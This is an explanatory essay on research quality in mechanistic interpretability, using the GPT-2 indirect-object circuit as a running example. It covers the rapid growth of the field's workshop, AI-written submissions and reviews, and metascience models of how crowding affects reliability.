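# Rapid Growth and Research Quality in AI Interpretability

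## What interpretability research does and how its quality can be judged

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs are good enough, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer has to study these numbers because there is no source code to consult.

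Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that explains a model's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name to the researcher Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 to distinguish his work from the methods then dominant in image recognition. People now use the term loosely, sometimes for the whole field. Sharkey and colleagues describe the work as usually having three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Most disputes about quality concern the testing.

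### A claim about 26 attention heads

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation of how it does this. The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. The paper claims that 26 of them together perform most of this task by finding all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Some heads detect the repetition, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

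The claim therefore has a "where" (these heads) and a "what" (this algorithm), and the evidence for one need not support the other.

To test it, the researchers measured the logit difference. A language model gives every candidate next word a raw score, called a logit, and the logit difference here is Mary's score minus John's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside their set with that head's average output over similar sentences about unrelated people. With only the 26 heads left intact, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. This comparison measures faithfulness, which is how well an explanation fits what the model computes.

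Other tests went less well. When the researchers disabled the name movers, performance dropped by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else began copying the name. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared what remained. The two stayed close for most choices of heads, but the paper reports that a deliberate search found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect.

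### The main tools and what each one measures

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered most to a model's output. For an image classifier, the usual method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. This measures the output's sensitivity to the input but doesn't examine the computation in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that different saliency methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction.

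A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. For example, they could record activations at the end of many Mary-and-John sentences and train a probe to predict which name came first. High accuracy would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also learn almost any pattern. Researchers can partly correct for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 95% is weak evidence about the model.

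Activation patching tests for cause and effect. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say the original sentence and a corrupted copy with other names in it, then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activations swapped for those from the original. The patching score of a component k is

Δ(k) = F(after patching k) − F(before patching),

where F is a metric such as the logit difference. If the corrupted run gives 0 and the patched run gives 1.2, the score is 1.2, and a large score counts as evidence that the component contributes to the behaviour. (In the reverse experiment, with corrupted activations going into a good run, a component that matters gives a negative score. Barez and colleagues subtract the other way round, so signs need checking from paper to paper.) The choice of metric is not innocent. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability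 Auditable*, warn that moving from logits to probabilities can reorder which components look important, and that a badly chosen corruption can produce large scores that mean nothing.

A circuit is a set of connected components that its discoverers believe carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues found their circuit of 26 heads largely by hand, working backwards from the output with a version of patching that alters single connections. Automated methods do something similar at scale, discarding every connection whose patching score falls below a threshold. Researchers then measure how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is running, and how much disappears when the circuit is removed.

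The last tool, the sparse autoencoder, addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activations from a few active units out of a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. Its standard scores are the reconstruction error and the number of units active at once, but both can be excellent even when the units correspond to nothing the model uses.

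### Four senses of quality

People who call an interpretability paper good, or unreliable, may mean quite different things.

One basic test of a result is whether it reproduces, meaning that the original code and data give the same result again. Some studies fail even this test. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated checker that repeated a circuit study written by an AI agent. The circuits overlapped, but a correlation reported as 0.66 came out as 0.72 in all three attempts, which suggests an error in the original calculation.

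Replication is more demanding, since it tests the same claim with a new implementation, new data or a new model. The Mary-and-John circuit has replicated fairly well. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) generated 200 new sentences of the original form and found that the circuit reached 89.5% of the model's score, compared with 87% in the original study. This was an easy test, because only the names, places and objects changed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) provided a harder one by analysing the task with sparse autoencoders. Its results on two example sentences largely agreed with the earlier account, but showed small differences in mechanism depending on which name comes first.

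A result can pass all these checks and still not hold for other models and inputs. Nainani and colleagues added "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and the part where John hands over the drink. Both names then occur twice, so an algorithm that removes repeated names has nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still favors "Mary", with about 89% confidence, so the algorithm cannot fully explain what the model does. The circuit also scored higher than the model it was supposed to explain. Its score was 1.285 times the model's on these sentences and 2.586 times on sentences that mention Mary three times, while a faithful circuit's ratio would stay near 1.

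The cause was the test itself. Running the circuit alone means cutting every path outside it, which leaves only one path into the repetition-detecting heads, starting at the second "John". The circuit can then suppress only John, so it gets the answer right without detecting which name was repeated.

Nainani and colleagues are fairly optimistic about their results, with some reason. When they searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. The original claim about which components are involved therefore still holds on these sentences, at least within this model, but the claim about what those components do does not. A paper's findings can thus replicate without generalizing, or one part of its claim can hold up while another part fails.

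There is less evidence from other models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found a similarly small set of heads acting directly on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies the same task in six models, including LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2. In each, it finds a subspace of the activations where intervening reverses the answer. This suggests the six models have something in common, though a shared subspace is a much less specific finding than a shared set of heads with identified roles.

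The last way to judge a result is by whether it answers a question worth asking. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", in other words because it looked solvable. Their defence is the one biologists give for studying fruit flies, that a narrow case understood in detail reveals things that turn up elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues set a more practical standard. For them, understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. A checklist for explainability papers in *Position* (2026) similarly includes a concrete real-world application. Wang and colleagues did try to use their knowledge of the circuit, by writing sentences that repeat both names. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that anyone could have found such sentences without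 the circuit, given enough effort.

No experiment settles what is worth asking, and that makes this the easiest of the four to neglect.

### Why the claims are hard to check

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a network against a known correct answer, as they can check an image classifier against correct labels. Nobody knows independently which attention heads in GPT-2 small are actually responsible for completing a given sentence, for example. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence such as faithfulness scores, or on null baselines, which are cases where a sound method should find nothing, such as a randomly initialized network.

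The indirect evidence can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard faithfulness tests sometimes rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. This happens because the tests switch off the rest of the model, which changes the conditions under which the remaining parts operate. The inflated scores on the repeated-name sentences seem to reflect the same problem. Peer review does not reliably catch such problems either. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods were too different to compare.

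A deeper difficulty is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the 85 down to one.

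One reply is that the problem may not matter. Physics has incompatible formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions, and an explanation that predicts and controls behaviour may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, but accepting it means giving up the claim to have found *the* mechanism. Another reply is that toy networks are a poor guide to language models. Méloux and colleagues grant that the two differ, but answer that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why it would.

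*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) offers evidence from the running example. Mahale preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results. The study applied automated circuit discovery to GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how widely it is spread. Among the 7,561 combinations that yielded a statement, 73.2% of pairs disagreed, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

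Part of that disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. But when the circuits were the same size and the statements about them did not mention size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about where the behaviour sits. Circuits of equal size were also more stable than random ones, so the method does detect something. The result covers only one model and one task, and it comes from automated tools rather than the careful manual work that identified the original 26 heads. Even so, it is hard to see how finding a single circuit with one choice of settings could justify calling it "the" circuit for a behaviour.

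*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common overstatements in the field, including claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives, inferring causes from probes alone, and inferring generality from one kind of input. Four language models, acting as raters, judged that between 34% and 51% of the claims they examined went further than their methods supported. The raters agreed only moderately, so this range is rough.

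### What fast growth might damage

Interpretability has grown very fast since 2023, and Lan and colleagues warn that studies of uncertain quality could overwhelm it. Three suspected harms underlie this worry. The first is the streetlight effect, in which researchers study what is easy to study, such as small public models and tasks with tidy answers, instead of the questions that most need answers. The second is a buildup of unreplicated case studies, in which each paper explains one behaviour in one model and nobody later tests the explanation. The third is metric convergence, in which researchers settle on a few scores, such as faithfulness or reconstruction error, and aim to improve them whether or not they measure what researchers want to know.

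## How fast the field has grown and what its submission records show

Mechanistic interpretability has had its own workshop at the big machine-learning conferences since 2024, and the number of submissions is a rough measure of the field's size. A workshop is a one-day meeting that runs alongside a conference and reviews its own papers. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that this one received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee were program chairs of the workshop and read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts themselves. They note that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 papers, roughly the size of ICLR, a major conference, in 2022.

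### The field's own growth and the general rise

All of machine learning is growing, so the raw figures overstate how much of the growth is specific to interpretability. The workshop met at the ICML conference in 2024 and 2026, and at NeurIPS in 2025. ICML's main track received 9,653 submissions in 2024, according to the *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics. It received 24,661 in 2026, according to the fact sheet from ICML (2026). The NeurIPS figure comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

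| Host conference | Workshop submissions | Main-track submissions | Workshop submissions per 100 in the main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | 9,653 | 1.5 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | 21,575 | 1.5 |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | 24,661 | 3.2 |

Over the two years, the workshop grew 5.6-fold and ICML grew 2.6-fold. If the workshop had grown at the same rate as ICML, it would have received about 365 papers in 2026 instead of 801. General growth explains a good part of the rise, but the workshop also roughly doubled in size relative to ICML.

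When that happened is less clear. The last column seems to put all of it in 2026, but NeurIPS was much larger than ICML in 2025. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists only 12,107 ICML submissions that year, and against that number the workshop had already reached 2.6 per 100.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's count of 801 submissions also overstates the amount of new research, because some of those papers appear in conference totals too. The workshop is non-archival, so authors can publish the same paper elsewhere. Its call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed work at any stage, including papers already accepted at ICML or under review at NeurIPS. This overlap would exaggerate the growth only if double submission has become more common.

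Some of the growth may also come from existing research changing its venue or its name. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people in mechanistic interpretability mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invite-only workshops. Some of them opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Language researchers who had studied the insides of models for years also began to call their work "mechanistic" as the word began to attract money and attention. A workshop with that word in its title would attract both groups even if neither did more research than before.

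Accepted conference papers give a more selective measure. In an automated count of 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, 2,328 (4.2%) were about AI safety. Interpretability was the largest safety subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, with 457. Adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest subject until interpretability overtook it in 2023. The total number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

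These numbers are less certain than they look. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, and the boundaries between its categories are unclear. One competing category covered truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, so a paper about saliency maps that never mentions safety could easily have been placed there. The 657 are best read as interpretability papers with a visible safety angle, and the total for interpretability as a whole is presumably higher. Some of the rise may also come from authors learning to mention safety in their abstracts. The count does not cover workshop papers and blog posts, where a lot of this work appears, and it does not show whether interpretability leads because it matters most or because it is easier to do.

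### More authors working alone

Arditi and colleagues found that as the workshop grew, the share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (nearly 200). They also found more submissions from people who were first author, usually the person who did most of the work, on more than one paper in the same year. These submissions rose from about 6% of the total in 2024 to 19% in 2026, and one person was first author on six.

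Solo papers make up roughly 180 of the 658 additional submissions, or a little over a quarter, so most of the growth did not come from individuals working alone with a chatbot. Excluding solo papers, the workshop still grew from about 130 papers to about 610, a factor of 4.7, compared with 2.6 for ICML.

Single-author papers are also increasing outside interpretability. In a comment under the post by Arditi and colleagues, someone writing for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reported that the journal's single-author papers had increased 13-fold in one year, and that the journal had begun to limit how many papers each author may submit.

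### AI-written papers

The program chairs are specialists in the subject, but they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. This frustrated them, so they decided to measure AI writing. Before review began, they ran two automated screens on all 801 submissions. One looked for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-generated, and the other checked bibliographies for references that do not exist. A chair then read every flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. They rejected 59 papers at this stage, about 7% of submissions.

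For the fuller analysis, they ran every paper and review through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text whose maker supplied free computing credits. Their method closely follows one that NeurIPS (2026) used on its position papers, which argue for a view rather than report experiments. The detector splits a paper into chunks of about 250 to 350 words and gives each chunk a probability of containing AI-generated text. A chunk is flagged if its probability is above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of its chunks that are flagged. A score of 75% doesn't mean that AI wrote 75% of the words, since a flagged chunk can be partly human-written.

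There is decent evidence that the detector rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. NeurIPS tried it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all from before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. In a second, small test, the organizers had a language model rework ten human-written passages in various ways. The detector passed the ones the model had only proofread or lightly edited, and flagged those the model had written from scratch.

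The exact percentages are less reliable than comparisons between groups of papers that went through the same procedure. When NeurIPS repeated its analysis with chunks of about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter chunks locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it, so neither figure is simply the right one.

Arditi and colleagues found that the share of flagged text in submissions to the interpretability workshop rose with each lower tier of acceptance and was highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop selected as its best, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors also contained more flagged text than average.

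Selection probably still worked at the top, since a large number of AI-written submissions arrived and very few reached the spotlight. But the gradient is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The desk-rejected papers were bound to score high on the detector, because it had helped pick them out. Reviewers who were already annoyed by AI prose may also have marked papers down for their style, in which case the gradient partly measures the reviewers' taste.

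A more serious limitation is that the detector responds only to writing style, so it can't assess whether a paper's findings are correct. A human-written paper would score near zero even if the circuit it reported were an artifact of the test. A sound paper could score high because its author, who isn't fluent in English, had a chatbot draft the text. The detector also can't identify whether an AI agent planned and ran the experiments behind a human-written paper. The workshop's records therefore can't establish whether the average finding has become less reliable. They do show that more of the submissions took little effort to write, and that reviewers had to spend time on them anyway.

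This is not limited to interpretability. NeurIPS sampled papers from its track for datasets and evaluations and found that the share with at least half their chunks flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. In the position-paper track, the 2026 figure was 70.5%, even though that track had told authors to write the text themselves.

### What acceptance meant in 2026

Acceptance to the workshop became harder to interpret in 2026. The conference gave it room for roughly 200 posters, or one for every four submissions. That is close to the acceptance rate at ICML's main track, which ICML reports as 27% (6,552 of 24,661 papers). But the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, judged that more papers were good enough than the space allowed, so the organizers accepted the extra ones as virtual posters.

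Including virtual posters, the overall acceptance rate was therefore above 25%, though how far above depends on how many there were. Comparing the 2026 rate with earlier years would be misleading, because it combines papers that won one of a limited number of in-person slots with papers that only had to meet a standard. Acceptance at the workshop is now weaker evidence of a paper's quality than an in-person presentation there.

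### AI-written reviews

Many of the reviewers who select papers were also using AI. Arditi and colleagues found hardly any sign of AI text in the reviews from 2024. Two years later, the detector flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and every chunk in 17% of them. These figures are coarse because each written field in a review is usually only a chunk or two long, but they are in line with the wider field. Pangram, which has a commercial interest in the subject, classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated.

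This matters more because AI-written reviews rated AI-written papers higher than human-written reviews did. Arditi and colleagues excluded every paper and review that the detector could not classify with confidence. Among the remaining heavily AI-generated papers, the average recommendation was 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written reviews.

That gap could arise because the two kinds of review went to different papers. To rule this out, the chairs compared scores within each of the 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one review of each kind. The gap was larger in this comparison, with scores from AI-written reviews averaging 1.38 points higher. Their ratings were also higher on all four components.

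Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for the paper's quality but not for differences between reviewers. People who have a chatbot write their reviews may already be less careful or more lenient, and might have given high scores anyway. The result also covers only 24 papers at one workshop, all of them AI-generated, so it cannot show on its own whether language models favour AI prose or score every paper generously. Either way, an AI-written review improves a weak paper's chances. If the share of such reviews keeps rising, there is less reason to expect that weak papers will be kept out of the top tier as reliably as they were in 2026.

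### Where the newcomers come from

Many of the people who built up mechanistic interpretability came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that they were often drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) has been a key way into the field since 2021. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in research grants. Student societies at many elite universities discuss the subject over free meals.

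Students seem to have responded. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Cornell Tech professor Sasha Rush, who observed in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. The workshop's 2025 edition drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 edition.

The safety movement's own programmes no longer seem to account for most of the growth, however, at least in safety research generally. MATS led 48 of the conference papers in the automated count, more than any other organization on the list. But only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available had an identifiable link to a safety organization or funder. That figure is a lower bound, because the search covered a fixed list of organizations and probably missed about a tenth of the links.

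Companies have been recruiting openly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the field was in a race against the growing power of models. He called it "an ideal time to join the field" and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also advertised research jobs at Anthropic, urged rival companies to invest more, and told neuroscientists that data is much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. He is open about his own interest, writing that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. No one can say how many people the essay recruited, and the workshop's numbers were probably already climbing when it appeared.

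He wrote that academics and independent researchers can study many parts of interpretability without the huge computing resources needed to train a leading model. This argument probably matters more than the exhortation. A student with a modest budget and a small public model such as GPT-2 can produce a real result.

Because interpretability research takes few resources, newcomers can start publishing before they know what others have already done. Saphra and Wiegreffe collect complaints from established language researchers about papers that reinvented known tools or ignored about five years of relevant work. They also note that the reading lists in popular beginners' guides often start in 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who follow these guides could miss the earlier debate about probes, including the finding that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations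 than from trained ones.

The same low cost makes the field suitable for AI agents. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called it "a dream problem for research agents", because the experiments run entirely on a computer and an agent can test its findings by intervening on the model. In his view, the bottleneck had by then shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produced.

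This makes it harder to explain why the workshop outgrew ICML. Arditi and colleagues think AI tools probably played a significant role in the rise, but they do not try to separate that effect from the growth of the research community. Every part of machine learning got the same tools at about the same time, which would suggest that the extra growth reflects real popularity. But the tools could also account for some of it if they reduced the resources needed for a paper more in interpretability than in areas that need expensive training runs.

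## Why crowded fields may produce less reliable findings

Interpretability has become crowded, and people who study how science works have given several reasons why crowding may make a field's findings less reliable. When many teams test the same claim, one of them may get a positive result by luck. Teams that fear a rival will publish first may stop work too early. Careless methods may also spread because they produce more papers. Each argument has a mathematical model, so it is possible to check what must be true for crowding to do harm.

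### Many teams testing one claim

The best-known argument comes from medicine. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treats a field as a collection of claims, each of them either true or false. R is the ratio of true to false claims among those that researchers test. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α. A test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β, so the test's power, its chance of detecting something real, is 1 − β. If n teams independently test the same claim and at least one of them gets a positive result, the probability that the claim is true is

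R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n).

Suppose researchers test 1,100 claims, of which 100 are true (R = 0.1), with the conventional α of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. If one team tests each claim, about 80 of the true claims will get a positive result, and so will about 50 of the 1,000 false ones, by chance. A claim with a positive result then has a 62% chance of being true (80 out of 130). If ten teams test each claim, practically all of the true claims will get at least one positive result, but so will about 401 of the false ones. A claim with at least one positive result then has only a 20% chance of being true.

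*Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) calls it a fallacy to conclude from this that findings from popular fields deserve less trust. The paper points out that the formula describes what a reader should believe after learning only that one or more of the n studies were positive, and does not describe any particular study. In the example, ten teams produce about 800 positive results on true claims and 500 on false ones, so 62% of positive results are still correct, the same as with one team. The 20% figure is lower because it counts each claim only once, even though a true claim gets about eight positive results and a false claim that gets any usually gets just one.

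How reliable the literature is depends on which results get published. If journals accept only the first positive result on each claim, the literature will contain about 501 papers, and only 20% of them will be right. But if all ten teams publish, readers of a false claim will typically see at most one positive result and nine or ten negative ones. A true claim would almost never fail nine tests out of ten at this level of power, so a claim with one positive result out of ten has only about a one in 770,000 chance of being true. The damage therefore comes from selective reporting, and extra teams add to it only by producing more false positives to select from.

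In a reply with the same title as his original paper, Ioannidis (2007) defended the formula but largely agreed about the cause of the problem. He blamed "furtive" competing teams that publicize their positive results, and he thought that many teams make genuine progress when they share everything.

Ioannidis's original essay also includes a term for bias, u, which is the proportion of would-be negative analyses that end up as positive findings, for instance because the researcher tried several analyses and reported the best. With the numbers above and a single team, a u of 0.3 lowers the probability that a positive finding is true from 62% to 20%. Bias can therefore reduce reliability as much as having ten teams did, even in a field with no crowding.

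Crowding could still raise u. *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research* (Pfeiffer and Hoffmann, 2009) distinguishes two effects. The "multiple testing effect" comes from having many honest teams, while the "inflated error effect" arises because competition gives each team a stronger incentive to manufacture a positive result. Only the second effect makes an individual paper less trustworthy.

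Goodman and Greenland object that Ioannidis treats very different practices as equally harmful, from fraud to emphasizing a secondary result that happens to be sound. They also calculate that setting the bias term, u, to 30% raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 34%, so the assumed value of u largely determines the conclusion. This seems right, and it means the formula can show how bias would do harm but can't measure how unreliable any actual field is.

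### Racing to publish first

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) model two scientists who have the same idea. Each knows that a rival may be working on it but cannot see the rival's progress. Each decides how much to invest in starting the project, then how long to work on it before publishing. Taking longer improves the work, with diminishing returns, but delays the reward and makes the rival more likely to finish first and take the larger share of the credit.

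Let Q(m) be the quality of a project after working time m. A scientist with no rival stops when the proportional rate of improvement, Q′(m)/Q(m), has fallen to r, the rate at which a delayed reward loses value. With a possible rival, Hill and Stein show that both scientists stop when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(c₁ − c₂) / (Δ(2c₁ − g(c₁ − c₂))).

Here g is the probability that the rival has managed to start, c₁ and c₂ are the credit for finishing first and second, and Δ is the largest possible gap between the two researchers' starting dates. Projects improve fastest at the beginning, so a larger right-hand side means that the researcher stops sooner.

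To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a project reaches 1 − e^(−m) of its potential after m years and that r is 10% a year. A scientist working alone would publish after 2.4 years, at 91% of the project's potential. If a rival is certain to start within a year before or after the scientist, and second place earns half as much credit as first, both will publish after 1.2 years, at 70%. Giving both places equal credit would restore the 2.4 years. The pressure to publish early also fades as the two starting dates become very spread out.

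The more troubling prediction is that the most important questions get the most hurried answers. Everyone who thinks of a promising project has reason to invest more in it, so a rival is more likely to be working on it too. Hill and Stein tested this on protein structures, where independent measures of quality exist, and found the predicted pattern.

A simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, produces a similar result in a different way. The simulated scientists differ in how much data they collect before publishing. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer to collect, which gives competitors more time to publish first. Each new generation tends to imitate the most successful scientists of the previous one. When the first to publish gets most of the reward, sample sizes shrink over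 generations, and stronger competition makes them shrink further.

In the same simulation, higher start-up costs for each study led to better research because they penalized scientists who ran many small studies. Large rewards for negative results made research worse. A small study is more likely to miss a real effect, but its negative results were rewarded as much as those from a large study, so scientists did best by running small studies and publishing whatever they found. Publishing negative results is the obvious remedy for selective reporting, and it does give readers a fuller picture, but rewarding those results heavily without checking their quality could produce many uninformative ones.

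In *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a first-person account of the project, one of the modellers recalls that a reviewer found the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair, and it also applies to Hill and Stein's theory. If extra time always improves the work and rivals always threaten to take the credit, we should expect people to hurry. These models show that the argument is consistent and what conditions it requires, but only data can show whether a real field meets those conditions.

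### Copying the methods that get published

People can also end up doing poor research without hurrying or noticing any rivals. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods in response to incentives. Each lab has an effort level, e, between 1 and 100, that represents how carefully it works. More effort reduces false positives but takes time. At each time step, a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). Its false-positive rate is W/(1 + (1 − W)e), where W is its statistical power. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and labs can publish only positive results on new hypotheses.

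With power fixed at 0.8, these formulas give the following output for three labs that do no replications:

| Effort | Studies started per 1,000 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 1,000 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 20% | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 680 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, and most of the difference comes from its false positives rather than its speed. At the end of each step, an old lab closes and a new one opens. The new lab copies, with small random changes, the methods of whichever lab has the best record in a random sample of ten. All labs begin with an effort of 75, but average effort falls towards the minimum over many generations.

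Smaldino and McElreath also tested whether replication could stop the decline. To avoid biasing the simulation towards their own hypothesis, they made the conditions very favourable to replication. Labs could always publish replications, for half the reward of a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, even when half of all studies were replications. The penalties often made careful labs better off on average, but some careless labs escaped them by luck and had the best records of all. New labs copied these top performers, so the average lab's results had little effect.

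*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a new version of the simulation, which Kohrt programmed from the written description before seeing the original code. It confirmed the main result but revealed a coding error that had stopped labs from acting on their own replication rates. With the error fixed, replication became so attractive that it made up nearly all research for a while. But labs chose low-effort replications because these were easy to publish, and effort still fell. An increase in replication papers therefore does not prove that researchers are checking results carefully.

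Smaldino and McElreath expect their conclusion to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort raises a lab's output. They add that it can fail where careers depend enough on the quality of a researcher's work and the respect of colleagues.

The number of labs in the simulation never changes, so it models the effects of rewarding quantity and doesn't directly test the effects of growth. The paper doesn't discuss this limitation. Growth might speed up the process by bringing in many newcomers who need methods to copy. It might also slow the process down, since a lab that can easily find money and students has less need to outpublish the others.

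### How more researchers can make findings more reliable

More researchers also means more people to check each claim, which can make findings more reliable. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to cases where several teams get a positive result. With the same numbers as before, a claim has a 90% chance of being true if at least three out of ten results are positive, compared with 20% if at least one is. Even if each study has a power of only 0.2, the probability is 74% with three positive results.

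Replication helps less when a claim was unlikely to be true to begin with. If only about one claim in 10,000 is true, as might be the case when someone searches a huge number of candidates without a theory, a claim with three positive results out of ten still has less than a 1% chance of being true.

Moonesinghe and colleagues stress that their calculation assumes complete reporting and no bias. It also assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. Suppose all ten teams use the same method, and a flaw in it gives every team a positive result on one in ten of the false claims. In the earlier example, about 100 false claims would then get positive results from all ten teams, and roughly ten more would get at least three by chance. A claim with three or more positive results would have only a 48% chance of being true. Having another ten teams repeat the same procedure would not help.

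A team that works differently would help, and a growing field is more likely to attract one. For example, testing more sentences of the original form would have kept confirming the Mary-and-John circuit. Problems with its algorithm appeared only when Nainani and colleagues tried sentences that repeated both names.

New researchers entering a field can bring other benefits, even in models that emphasize the drawbacks. In Hill and Stein's model, a second scientist makes it more likely that somebody starts the project. If each has a 50% chance of starting it, the chance that at least one does is 75%. Rewarding scientists for being first also encourages them to share results quickly and can spread them over more problems, according to the account of Tiokhin and colleagues' project. Ioannidis concedes that a popular field may develop larger studies and better standards.

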